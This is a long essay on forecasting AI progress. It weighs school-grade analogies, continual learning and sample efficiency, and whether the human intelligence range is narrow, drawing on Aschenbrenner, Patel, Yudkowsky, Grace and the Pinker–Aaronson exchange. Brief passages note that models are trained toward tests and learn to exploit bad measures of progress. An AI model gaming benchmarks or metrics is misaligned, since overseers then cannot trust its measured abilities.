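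Shah and colleagues describe this match as weak, and the two periods overlap a good deal. They tested no children themselves, and they could follow only one family of models, so the order of the training text might explain the pattern. After 20 billion tokens, less than a tenth of the way through training, the models kept getting better at grammar, puzzles and predicting text, but they stopped becoming more like people, and their resemblance on numbers and concepts became unstable. Aschenbrenner mentions a 2024 model trained on 15 trillion tokens, 750 times as many, so any period resembling childhood would end very early in such a model's training.

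The largest direct comparison with children is *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026). It compared 22 models with 1,547 children aged five to twelve in Colombia, Canada and Germany, using six sets of multiple-choice questions, most with pictures. The models did well at vocabulary, understanding sentences and mathematics. In one of the comparisons, two of the three commercial models, GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, got every mathematics question right. But no model did much better than guessing at mental rotation, which means deciding which of two shapes is a turned copy of another and which is its mirror image. Other networks built for this task can do it well, so the weakness is in these models, not in computers in general.

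The study also helps to show what a grade assumes. To score the children, Tan and colleagues used a standard formula from educational testing, which in its simplest form is

chance of a correct answer = e^(θ − δ) / (1 + e^(θ − δ))

Here θ is the child's ability and δ is the difficulty of the question. Suppose a counting question has a difficulty of −2 and a fractions question has a difficulty of 2. A child of ability 0 has an 88% chance of answering the counting question correctly and a 12% chance on the fractions question. A child of ability 4 has a chance of over 99% on the counting question and 88% on the fractions question. The counting question is easier at every value of θ, which is why one number can describe a child's level in mathematics.

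Children struggled most with multiplication and fractions, while the models struggled most with questions that involved counting objects in a picture. A test of fractions would place the models several years above the grade they would get on a test of counting, so no single value of θ, including an average of the two, can describe both abilities.

The school scale works better within some subjects. In mathematics and sentence comprehension, the smallest models made mistakes like those of less able children, who were often younger, and larger models made mistakes like those of more able children. This pattern did not appear in vocabulary or in a picture version of the matrix puzzles.

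Some tests make models look younger still. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* describes BabyVision, a set of 388 tasks such as following a line through a maze or counting hidden blocks. Its makers compared models with 80 children, and most of the leading models they tested scored below the average three-year-old. By June 2026 LLM Stats listed a newer model, Kimi K2.6, at 68.5% on these tasks, so the comparison with toddlers may already be out of date.

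### Whether the ladder leads to research

Aschenbrenner's conclusion depends on the next steps leading to original research, which doesn't follow from the earlier steps even if every grade so far is right. He rated GPT-2 a preschooler for a few things it could already do, such as writing a plausible sentence. But a preschooler can become a researcher because she can learn, including by finding out what she doesn't know and asking about it. GPT-2 could not do this, and Aschenbrenner listed the lack of long-term memory among the handicaps that models still had in 2024. The automated researchers he predicts, by contrast, learn from every experiment they run. The scale therefore starts with a few narrow skills and ends with nearly everything a scientist can do, without showing when models become able to learn on the job.

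The grade is also in tension with his claim, elsewhere in the essays, that an AI researcher's job is fairly straightforward. If the job is straightforward and GPT-4 was already a smart high-schooler, thousands of copies of it should have been able to make at least some discoveries in 2023. He would presumably reply that they were hobbled, but then the forecast depends more on removing the hobbles than on moving up a grade.

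Another objection is that comparing AI to a student hides how the work gets done. One critic compares the search for AGI with attempts to build a bacterium from scratch. In 2010 scientists at the J. Craig Venter Institute assembled a complete genome from chemically made pieces of DNA and put it into a cell, which lived and divided. In 2016 they made a version with the smallest genome of any self-reproducing organism. Anyone judging by results would have said they had almost built a bacterium from scratch. But they had copied the genes from a natural bacterium, so the living cell was very little evidence of how close they were to being able to design one.

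Language models learned to write from people's writing, and they may also have copied much of the thinking behind a good answer from it. When a student writes a good essay, teachers can assume she has the abilities people normally use to write one, but they can't assume this about a model.

This argument was stronger when models mostly did things that people had already done. When Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, it had no earlier proof to copy. The argument still has force for work that a computer cannot check, because developers have little except human examples to train models on for that work.

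### The forecast two and a half years later

Aschenbrenner was right on the most important point, that progress would continue. In 2024, when many people thought AI had stalled, he answered that the next models were still in preparation. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, and the top score on it rose from 147 in April 2025 to nearly 159 in March 2026. It rose almost twice as much between November and March as between April and August, a period of about the same length. Each score is uncertain by a couple of points, so the rise is clearer than the acceleration.

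His prediction about GPQA, a set of questions in biology, physics and chemistry, also came true. People with doctorates in the subject scored about 80%, and the best model he knew of scored about 60%. He expected AI to master the test within a generation or two of models. AI Stats lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 94.3% in February 2026.

His predictions about unhobbling also held up well. In 2024, he estimated that models could usefully do about as much thinking as a person does in a few minutes. He guessed that modest extra training would teach them to plan, notice their mistakes and carry on for much longer. Models that reason at length appeared the same year. By March 2026, time horizons, which measure something slightly different, had reached about 12 hours.

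School grades predicted models' abilities badly. A pupil who has reached doctoral level should be able to do what younger children can, but in a test reported in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the best model read analogue clocks correctly 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people. Most children learn to do this at primary school. Models may well have improved at it since, but general-purpose models had already reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, so they could do high-level mathematics before they could reliably read a clock.

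AI models have shown a similar weakness in unfamiliar games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the two models kept mistaking new games for ones they knew from training, such as Tetris, Frogger and Breakout. They built a theory of the whole game from a superficial likeness and wasted their moves testing it. A clever high-schooler would probably have abandoned the theory after a few failed moves. Developers have since released stronger models than these two.

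The jump in economic value has not clearly arrived either, since even software firms that let AI write nearly all their code have sped up only moderately. Aschenbrenner could reply that today's models are the intermediate ones he described, which firms have to adapt to, and that a model that works like a colleague is still to come.

This unevenness doesn't refute his main forecast, which requires AI to do AI research by the end of 2027, still a year away. An AI researcher doesn't have to rotate shapes mentally or read a clock, so the gaps matter to the forecast only if they include something that research requires. He describes the job as reading papers, thinking of questions, running experiments and interpreting the results. Models are already very good at writing the code for experiments, and have probably sped up research at Anthropic. They seem much weaker at thinking of questions, judging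 by the unusable tests they designed for METR.

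## The saxophone pupil: whether AI can learn from practice

A school grade describes what a pupil can do on the day of the exam. An employee who starts a job at the same level will usually be much better at it six months later, but today's AI models will not. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks this is why companies still pay people for work that looks easy for a language model, and he illustrates the difference with a saxophone lesson in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025).

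A child learns the saxophone by blowing into it, listening to the sound and adjusting. Patel imagines a teacher who instead sends each pupil away at the first mistake and writes down what went wrong. The next pupil reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without ever having touched a saxophone. The teacher improves the notes after every failure, but no pupil plays well, because nobody can learn the instrument from written instructions. Patel thinks people who use language models are in this teacher's position. They can rewrite their instructions as often as they like, but each session starts with a model that has never done the job.

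He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get models to help with his podcast by tidying transcripts, choosing clips and co-writing essays. These are short tasks with text as both input and output, and he rated the models five out of ten at them. He kept paying people to do the work. A model might start at a higher level, but the people noticed what the audience liked and got better.

His claim is about how a system learns, so a higher starting level doesn't address it. Suppose an editor starts at 50 on some scale of usefulness and gains 5 points a month, while a model starts at 70 and stays there. The editor would overtake the model after four months, or after six if the model started at 80. A higher starting level would be enough for an employer who needs help for only three months, because the editor would still be behind the model. In Jones's comparison with horses, by contrast, the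 machines improve while the workers stay at the same level.

### Where a model keeps what it learns

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly one part of the network influences another. Developers adjust the weights during training and freeze them before release. *Teaching AI to learn*, from the news site Transformer (January 2026), explains why developers don't let the weights keep changing. New training tends to overwrite old knowledge, a problem that researchers call catastrophic forgetting. They first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and it still affects large ones. Malicious users could also corrupt a model that learned from everything they typed.

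A model can still learn from the text of a session while it lasts, which researchers call in-context learning. When Patel writes an essay with a model, its suggestions for the first few paragraphs are bad. Once he has rewritten a paragraph and told the model what was wrong, its next suggestions improve. The improvement is lost when the session ends, because the model's weights haven't changed.

Companies try to preserve some of what a model learns in use by writing it down. Claude can look up facts about a user in a separate database, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, summarizes long sessions. Patel found that Claude Code would often undo improvements that had taken a lot of work, because the summary left out the reasons for them. Transformer compares such a model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body.

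Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further, can produce lasting changes. Low-rank adaptation is a cheap and popular version in which developers leave the original weights unchanged and train a small extra set. Transformer likens this to putting sticky notes in a cookbook, which works for changing a recipe but not for turning the book into a motorcycle repair manual. Developers can also use reinforcement learning to reward models for correct answers in mathematics and coding, but someone first has to build the practice task and a way of scoring it.

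Patel doubts that anyone can do this for a whole job. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he recalls a dinner where a biologist described having to decide whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and easy to train for. Patel objects that workers do a hundred such tasks a day, many specific to one laboratory or office, and that a training programme for each would not be worth building.

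Continual learning would remove the need for these programmes. The model would change a little after each correction and keep the improvement the next day, without losing its older skills.

### The student who practised for 10,000 hours

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, made a related comparison between two students when Patel interviewed him for *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* in November 2025. One student practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel and Sutskever agreed that the second student would have the better career. Sutskever thinks models resemble the first student, only more so, because developers collect every competition problem and then generate more.

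Sutskever was trying to explain why models do so well on hard tests and then blunder at ordinary work. In his example, a programmer asks a model to fix a bug, and the model introduces a second one. When the programmer points this out, the model apologises and brings back the first. He suspects that companies choose training tasks with the tests in mind. If models also generalise poorly from those tasks, they would get high scores without becoming good programmers.

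Patel asked what the second student had been doing before those 100 hours. He said people have suggested the first fifteen or so years of life, or evolution, as answers. Sutskever saw some truth in both, but pointed out that a fifteen-year-old has taken in only a tiny fraction of the data a model is trained on. She knows much less than the model, but she knows it more deeply and would not make the mistakes that AIs make. Sutskever's only name for the second student's advantage was "it", and he remembered a fellow undergraduate who had it.

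Patel's saxophone pupils never get to build on their own practice, while Sutskever's first student does but needs an enormous amount of it (poor sample efficiency). Solving one problem would not solve the other. If a model updated its weights every night but needed ten thousand corrections to learn one preference, it would be little use to Patel, who could never give an editor that much feedback.

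### Twenty hours of driving lessons

Patel estimates the size of the difference in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026). Someone who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million words by adulthood. The leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, or about 50,000 to a million or more times as much. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Patel estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as a teenager takes in during the 16 years since birth.

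The distances the cars have driven provide a rough check. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles without a driver, and Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its supervised self-driving software. The table assumes an average speed of 30 miles per hour and a teenager who has been awake 16 hours a day.

| | Hours | Compared with the lessons | Compared with 16 years awake |
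|---|---|---|---|
| Driving lessons | 20 | 1 | |
| Teenager's waking life | 93,000 | 4,700 times | 1 |
| Waymo's cars | 6.7 million | 330,000 times | 70 times |
| Tesla's cars | 330 million | 17 million times | 3,600 times |

Tesla falls within Patel's range and Waymo well below it. These are only rough figures for training data, since the companies learn more from some miles than others and also train on simulated driving. The size of the gap depends mostly on whether growing up counts as practice. It should count at least partly, because a teenager who has never driven already knows that a child may run into the road after a ball.

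Patel considers several other explanations for the gap. One is that evolution did most of the training in advance. But the human genome holds only about 3 gigabytes, while the leading models fill terabytes, so the genome is too small to contain a trained network. He thinks genes are more likely to specify how the brain learns and what it tries to achieve. Another explanation is that children learn from sight, sound and touch as well as words. By his estimate, counting this input would raise their total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens and greatly shrink the gap. He replies that blind and deaf people take in far less and are just as intelligent.

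A third possibility is that models are simply too small, since larger ones learn more from the same data. Patel tests this with a formula from DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, N is the number of weights, D is the number of tokens in its training data, and the other symbols are constants. When developers divide a fixed amount of computation between size and data in the best way, the size term, A/N^α, equals β/α times the data term. The study's values were roughly 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β, so the size term is 0.82 times the data term. An infinitely large model would have no size term. Its data term could therefore be 1.82 times as large without making its predictions any worse, and it could manage with less data by a factor of

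1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

Patel rounds this up to ten. He thinks people are thousands to millions of times more efficient than models, and concludes that people must learn differently. Nobody has tested the formula on anything close to an infinite model, but the formula would have to be badly wrong for size alone to close a gap that large.

### Why a slow learner might be good enough

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks developers don't need to make models learn as people do. Transformer quotes him as saying that if they "keep scaling systems", they will get something "indistinguishable from how humans do it". Aeroplanes similarly fly without flapping their wings. A model that could search every draft, message and result from a job might behave as if it remembered the job, even if its weights stayed fixed. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could already take in about two million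 tokens at once, or roughly 25 novels, which is more than most people have written about their work.

The saxophone also suits Patel's argument better than most office jobs would, because playing it depends heavily on control of breath and fingers, which is hard to describe in words. And his pupils are complete beginners, whereas a model starts with far more training than any person gets. The model may be more like a professional saxophonist who joins a band for one night and reads the last player's notes on how the band likes its solos. Notes work well for that, but they would help less with an editor's sense of what an audience enjoys, which the editor may be unable to put into words.

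If longer contexts and better notes are mostly enough for models to learn from practice, models will get better at learning gradually, with no single breakthrough. Patel expects true continual learning to improve gradually too. Companies like to release new features quickly, so he thinks a poor version will appear well before a good one. He compares this with in-context learning, which GPT-3 demonstrated in 2020 and developers are still improving. One commenter on his December essay described a similar progression in *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress in which companies first update their models every month, then every week, and only later find a better method.

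The commenter also argued that AI could make up for slow learning by running many copies. Suppose an AI needs 1,000 times as much practice as a person to learn a job, but 10,000 copies can practise at once and pool what they learn. Together they would learn the job in a tenth of the time a person needs, or about 18 days instead of six months. This works only if there are enough places to practise. The commenter's counterexample was war, because nobody can send 1,000 copies to fight 1,000 different wars. Patel's podcast has the same problem, since it has only one audience.

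Patel also expects diminishing returns from pooling. The first thousand AI consultants would each learn a lot from their work, but the millionth would rarely find anything the others had missed.

Slow learning can also be worth paying for. No employer would wait for a person who had to read every public program on GitHub to become a competent programmer. But a model has to do this only once, and its developer can then sell the skill in billions of sessions. Poor sample efficiency is therefore less of a problem for tasks that many workplaces share than for tasks that only one workplace has.

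### Continual learning in 2026

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that someone would solve continual learning "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Google had already published two designs that attracted attention. Titans, from December 2024, pairs a frozen main model with a small memory network that changes its own weights when something surprising happens. Nested Learning, from November 2025, combines layers that change immediately with slower ones that protect older knowledge.

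HOPE, a model built on Nested Learning, beat standard models on several benchmarks. But it had at most 1.3 billion weights, compared with an estimated trillion in Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the method was probably "just making the model forget a little bit less". Google's tests measured how well HOPE kept old knowledge. They did not show whether it could learn a new skill in a real workplace, which is what Patel wants from an editor.

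In August, Patel (2026) retold the saxophone story in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* and still wrote about continual learning as something to come. He expected it to make changing suppliers harder, because a customer would be trading the equivalent of an experienced employee for an untrained intern. Safety tests before release would be less informative if the model changed every day. He also expected the company with the best model to pull further ahead, because more users would give it more practice. He didn't explain how this fit with his view in December that rivals would soon copy the first success and that extra practice would help less and less.

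### Patel's change of mind

Patel's forecasts changed little during the first year and a good deal in the autumn of 2026:

| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | Even odds that by 2028 AI can do a small business's taxes from start to finish, and that by 2032 it learns any office job as well as a person does |
| December 2025 | A first version of continual learning in 2026, with human-level learning perhaps 5 to 10 years later |
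| November 2026 | AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and as good as the best experts in every field by 2030 |

He had never thought that the inability to learn on the job would hold AI back for long. In 2025 he expected models to become much more valuable once they could do so, because one AI could combine the experience of all its copies. Until then, he thought, models would automate many tasks but few whole jobs, and if progress stopped, less than a quarter of office employment would disappear.

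Patel (2026) explains his new dates in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November. Other forecasters also shortened their timelines that month, as Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Patel's first reason is that AI already speeds up AI research. Besides METR's findings at Anthropic, he cites OpenAI's report that the heaviest AI users among its researchers increased their use from about $1,000 a day to over $7,000 a day during the summer. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

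Patel was also struck by how quickly AI had improved at mathematics. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. He accepts the philosopher Toby Ord's point that there is little sign of AI asking deep new questions, but replies that AI solved a famous problem without being able to ask them.

Patel thinks this kind of ability is even more useful in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, but an AI company mainly wants a method that works, and it can measure whether a method does. Persistence and wide reading help a lot in such work. Douglas has argued, for example, that researchers could have invented the transformer two years earlier, because many of the ideas were already available.

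Patel kept his premise that models do not learn as people do. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, published eleven days later, he says that models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits how much work they can do. He says GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, "but it can't be my video editor".

His earlier forecast also relied on a premise that is not in the saxophone story, which was that AI would not discover how to learn like a child while it still lacked a child's ability to learn. In December 2025 he called the opposite view "super implausible" and compared it to the joke about losing money on every sale but making it up in volume. He has since dropped the premise and now thinks that models can do enough of the research without being able to learn like a child. In the analogy, none of the pupils can play the saxophone yet, but they may be able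 to invent a better way of teaching it.

His new forecast requires much more acceleration than anyone has measured. He expects automated research to produce as much progress in one year as there was in the roughly six years between GPT-3 and GPT-6. METR found that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as a year earlier, so the pace would still have to triple.

A reader, Cindy Wu, objected that most of the difficulty lies in finding a good measure of progress, because models learn to exploit bad ones. Patel answered that researchers already have a good measure, which is how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and could also time how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. The second measure is closer to the ability the saxophone pupils lack, and ARC Prize's new games already test something like it. But researchers can score a game quickly, whereas finding out what an AI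 editor has learned from six months on the job may take six months. Automated research could therefore produce models that quickly master new games well before it produces an AI editor that Patel would hire.

*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out that METR studied only AI research. People who expect slower progress often accept that AI will automate that work, but think that becoming expert in other fields takes data that AI companies would still have to collect. METR's findings don't count against this view. Tadepalli finds it plausible but hasn't studied it closely.

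Lambert (2026) also expects rapid progress without a new kind of learner. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, he predicts that models will be superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to train AI on large numbers of chips. He thinks this will make experiments much easier but will not make the models "dramatically different in nature". Lambert never thought that AI had to learn as people do to be useful. Patel argued for more than a year that AI's inability to learn this way was its main weakness, but he now makes the stronger forecast, that AI will match the best human experts in every field by 2030.

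## One scale from animals to Einstein

Whether Patel's new forecast is plausible depends partly on how far an expert is from an ordinary person. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI, thinks the two are very close together on a sensible scale.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *My Childhood Role Model*, draws a line on which distance represents difference in brain design. A mouse is near the left-hand end, followed by a chimpanzee, then a "village idiot" with Einstein right beside him, and the line continues a long way past Einstein. Yudkowsky argues that people see a wide gap between the village idiot and Einstein only because they never deal with any other kind of mind. Both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and Einstein may have had a few small genetic improvements, which Yudkowsky compares to engine tweaks. A chimpanzee's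 brain is much further from either. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later made the picture widely known.

When Yudkowsky showed the line at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter said that Einstein should be "way off on the right". The two men may have been measuring different things, since people whose brains have nearly the same design can differ greatly in the physics they produce.

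The spacing matters because of what it implies about timing. If AI moves along the line at a steady speed, then

time to cross the human range = length of the range / speed

In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, Alexander (2017) illustrates this with invented dates. Suppose AI reaches the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030. Someone who spaces the minds evenly would expect it to reach the level of an ordinary person in 2040 and Einstein in 2050. On Yudkowsky's scale, it might reach the ordinary person's level on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's the next day. Even if the human range were a fiftieth as long as the distance from chimpanzee to ordinary person, AI would cross it in about ten weeks. This is an extreme form of overtaking, in which steady progress gives almost no warning. The argument assumes that the distance between two designs reflects how much work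 it takes to get from one to the other.

### From apes to civilisation

A related argument compares humans with chimpanzees. According to *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*, our ancestors seem to have been no more capable than chimpanzees, and in a geologically short time their descendants had language, art and science. Human brains are roughly three times as large as chimpanzee brains. If a threefold increase in much the same tissue allowed apes to develop civilisation, a modest increase in the size of an AI model might have an equally dramatic effect.

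GPT-3 had over a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2, a much larger increase than the threefold one in brain size from apes to humans. GPT-3 was clearly better, but the improvement was far smaller than the difference between an ape and a physicist. A defender of the argument could reply that a threefold increase matters only near some threshold. If so, we can't tell from brain sizes alone whether a particular model is near it.

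The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave a different answer in a February 2018 essay. Natural selection favours traits that help animals leave descendants. It wasn't selecting chimpanzees for the abilities that led to civilisation, so their lack of those abilities doesn't show that they are hard to build up gradually. A trait that nobody is trying to improve can change abruptly as a side effect of something else. For instance, phone makers added a bright flash for photographs, and millions of people suddenly had a torch in their pocket. AI developers are trying to make models useful, so Christiano expects usefulness to rise fairly smoothly.

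Ngo, in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, divides this reply into two claims. The first is that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had favoured the ability to accumulate culture all along. The second is that AI developers, unlike evolution, will keep pursuing whatever makes their systems more capable. The second claim is only partly true, because developers look for such changes but can be slow to exploit simple ones. Letting a model reason at length before it answers seems an obvious idea, yet models trained to do this appeared only in 2024.

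Ngo concentrates on culture because nearly all intellectual work builds on what other people have found out. People with brains about as large as ours lived for tens of thousands of years before anyone built a city, so brain size cannot be the whole explanation. A simple model shows how much copying could matter. Suppose each generation works out an amount a of new knowledge for itself and retains a fraction r of what the previous generation knew. The total then settles at

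K = a / (1 − r)

A species that retains half its knowledge ends up with 2a, one that retains 90% with 10a, and one that retains 99% with 100a. Going from 90% to 99% multiplies the stock of knowledge by ten without making any individual more inventive. Small improvements in teaching and memory could therefore have produced most of the difference between apes and people.

Language models learn from much of what people have written, so they start with the benefit of culture and don't have to repeat that jump. But, as Patel complains, they lose most of what they learn at work when a session ends. A method that let thousands of copies keep and share their lessons would raise r for AI and might produce another jump.

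Some writers expect a different kind of leap. Evolution slowly built human brains, which then learned far faster than evolution could. Training might likewise build something inside an AI that improves it faster than training does. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope argues that human evolution is not evidence for such a leap.

### A yard full of rocket cars

Yudkowsky's inference has a separate weakness, which Grace (2015) explains with an analogy in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*. An enthusiast has a yard full of rocket cars that look almost identical, but some can do a few hundred miles per hour and others barely move. She is also building her own car, which is not yet quite as fast as the slowest of them. Since the cars in the yard are so similar, she expects hers to become very fast soon after it reaches two miles per hour.

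She overlooks that the slow cars are fast cars with something broken. A mechanic can fix a faulty fuel tank in an afternoon because somebody has already designed the rest of the car. Grace estimates that it took about two centuries to get from the first car that could exceed two miles per hour to a rocket car. The least able people may likewise have the same brain design as the most able, with more faults in it. Someone whose robot thinks about as well as a severely impaired person doesn't already have a better design that only needs repair.

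Evolutionary theory gives a reason to expect these faults. New harmful mutations keep appearing, and natural selection keeps removing them. In the simplest case, the two balance when

frequency of a harmful variant ≈ mutation rate / disadvantage to a carrier

If a mutation arises once in 100,000 copies of a gene and reduces its carriers' offspring by 1%, about one copy in 1,000 will have it. That frequency depends on the mutation rate and the harm, not on how hard it would be to design a better brain. People would vary in intelligence whether the next improvement was easy or nearly impossible, so we can infer little about the difficulty from the variation. Grace allows that the variation would be informative if the harm from a typical mutation tended to match the difficulty of designing a small improvement.

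Grace adds that a dead person's brain can closely resemble a living one. AI passed the level of a dead brain years ago, and nobody took this as a sign that it was about to overtake the living. A reader objected that dead brains lack electrical activity, which is surely the important part. Grace agreed and said this was why similar structure is not enough.

The same reader suggested that computers might quickly become better versions of a single design. Grace thought it would be strange if a field that was trying hard had a good design but only broken examples of it. Something a little like that did happen later. Aschenbrenner's account of how "unhobbling" improved GPT-4 implies that the model had a good design but was held back by faults that could be fixed.

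The analogy removes a reason for thinking that the human range is narrow. It doesn't show that the range is wide.

### How long the crossing has taken

To find out, AI Impacts measured how long machines took to cross the range of human performance on particular tasks. The figures come from *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) for draughts, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) for Go, and *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) for recognising objects in photographs.

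| Task | Years to reach the bottom of the human range | Years to cross it |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | About 0 | About 49 (1957 to 2006) |
| English draughts | About 4 | About 38 (1956 to 1994) |
| Go | Under 19 | Over 30 (before 1987 to 2017) |
| Recognising objects | Over 14 | 3, from an untrained person's level to a trained person's |

Machines took about twenty years to go from beginner to high professional level in the video game StarCraft, according to AI Impacts (2020). In all three board games, machines took far longer to cross the human range than to reach it, which is the opposite of what Yudkowsky's line implies. Object recognition is the only task in the table that fits his line.

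Some of the dates are rough. The draughts crossing ends in 1994 because the program Chinook drew six games that year with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew due to illness. Early Go programs rarely played in human tournaments, so their ratings are partly guesses. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a project that tried to collect more cases, found that researchers often test programs only against experts, which leaves no record of when the programs passed beginners.

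Alexander had once used Go as evidence for a fast crossing. In 1997 the best program beat an eleven-year-old only with a large handicap in its favour, and as late as September 2015 no program was known to have beaten a professional in a fair game. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1. Alexander later concluded from Grace's data that Go programs had been improving for a long time before that win, and he looked for why it had taken so long.

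One possibility is that people use very little of their brains' power on games. He imagines a child with an expensive gaming computer that her parents have locked to run only Minecraft. When she needs a calculator, she builds an extremely slow one out of Minecraft blocks. Brains that evolved for other purposes might play chess in a similarly inefficient way, with experts coming closer to using their brains' full power. But driving uses the abilities brains are best at, and in 2017 self-driving cars also seemed stuck between the worst and best human drivers.

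Another possibility is that the human range really is enormous. Alexander imagined a scale on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. A project that gained four points a year would reach the chimpanzee in five years but take another 45 to reach Einstein, with over 37 of those spent within the human range. He compared this to animal sizes, where he said two subspecies of blue whale differ by more than a bacterium and an elephant do. He found the idea shocking but had no better explanation. It also alarmed him, because if evolution took so short a time to move people so far beyond apes, intelligence may be easy to increase.

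The time AI takes to cross the human range depends on speed as well as distance. Language models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and in 2026 one helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so they crossed most of the human range in mathematics in under four years. AI companies spend vastly more on their models than anyone spent on draughts, so this may reflect a higher speed rather than a shorter distance. Either way, the crossing times in board games would have been a poor guide to mathematics.

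### Horsepower and superpowers

All these arguments assume that minds have an amount of intelligence, which the psychologist Steven Pinker denies. In June 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published an exchange with him about whether larger language models would lead to AGI, *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022). Pinker has long defended *g*, the statistical factor that summarises how people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. But in his essay in the exchange, he compares *g* to horsepower, which is a meaningful measure of a car but doesn't explain how cars move. He defines intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. On this definition there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and he expects AI to consist of "just better and better gadgets".

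Aaronson admitted that he had no definition of superintelligence but offered an example. An AI that simulated Einstein's brain a thousand times faster could start with the physics of 1904 and find special relativity within hours. If there were similar copies of other great scientists and writers, people would have little intellectual work left except to understand the results.

Pinker replied that Einstein was not exceptional outside his own field, and that thinking faster would not improve his proposals for world government. He also argued that the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. If each extra symbol multiplies the candidates by ten, a thousandfold speed-up lets a blind search reach theories only three symbols longer. Aaronson answered that the simulated Einstein would not search blindly, because by assumption he has the real Einstein's talent for skipping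 bad theories.

Pinker's other point, that scientists have to wait for telescopes, laboratories and clinical trials, is harder to rebut. If that waiting takes up a tenth of a project's time, even an infinitely fast thinker could finish the project only ten times faster.

Aaronson's *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* continued the exchange in July, after the writer Sarah Constantin asked why *g* should stop making sense just above the human maximum. Pinker compared *g* to a magazine's overall rating of cars. A car with a better engine will often have better suspension and a better sound system too, but nobody can design a supervehicle by extrapolating the rating. He also compared superintelligence to Superman's powers. Anyone could list and recognise them, but no single physiology provides flight, X-ray vision and great strength. Engineers built aircraft and X-ray machines using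 separate technologies.

Aaronson pointed out that a nineteenth-century sceptic could have said the same about computers. Sending letters, playing music, keeping accounts and simulating physics would have seemed like unrelated tasks, yet one kind of machine turned out to do them all. He also saw no reason why human brains should be near a physical limit, since the width of the birth canal and the food supply had restricted their size.

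Pinker's horsepower example supports the opposing view more than he intended, because it shows that a quantity can support forecasts without being a mechanism. Horsepower doesn't explain how a car moves, but engineers can use it to predict top speed, because the power a car needs rises with the cube of its speed. However, power has a unit and a known law connecting it to speed, and nobody has found either for *g*.

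### The open letters of 2026

The argument resumed on 20 September 2026, when Alexander challenged Pinker on social media to a public debate. Pinker declined, saying that staged debates reward clever put-downs, and set out his objections in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). One objection was that people who fear AI treat intelligence as a quantity of power and extrapolate it from animals to dull people, clever people and beyond.

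In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replied on 6 October that his case needs nothing so elaborate. He argued that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the models will surpass people. He added that Pinker had doubted such progress at every stage. In 2022, for example, Pinker doubted that each larger model would avoid the blunders of the one before, such as failing to add one trophy to two. Later models had no trouble with that sum. Pinker had also conceded in 2022 that GPT-3 had proved his intuitions about such networks wrong.

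Alexander then offered evidence that other animals have something like *g*. Psychologists have found that rats that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Reader, Hager and Laland reported a similar general factor across primate species, and MacLean and colleagues extended the comparison to birds. The MacLean study is weaker support than Alexander implies, because it used two tests of self-control, a narrow basis for a claim about general intelligence. Alexander suggested that the factor may depend on something as simple as the number of neurons.

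His other evidence comes from AI. The models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without special training in each. This is good evidence that the next model will be better at many things at once, but weaker evidence for a single underlying ability. Later models have had more computing power, more data and better training, which would improve many skills together even if the skills were largely unrelated, just as newer cars have better engines and better radios.

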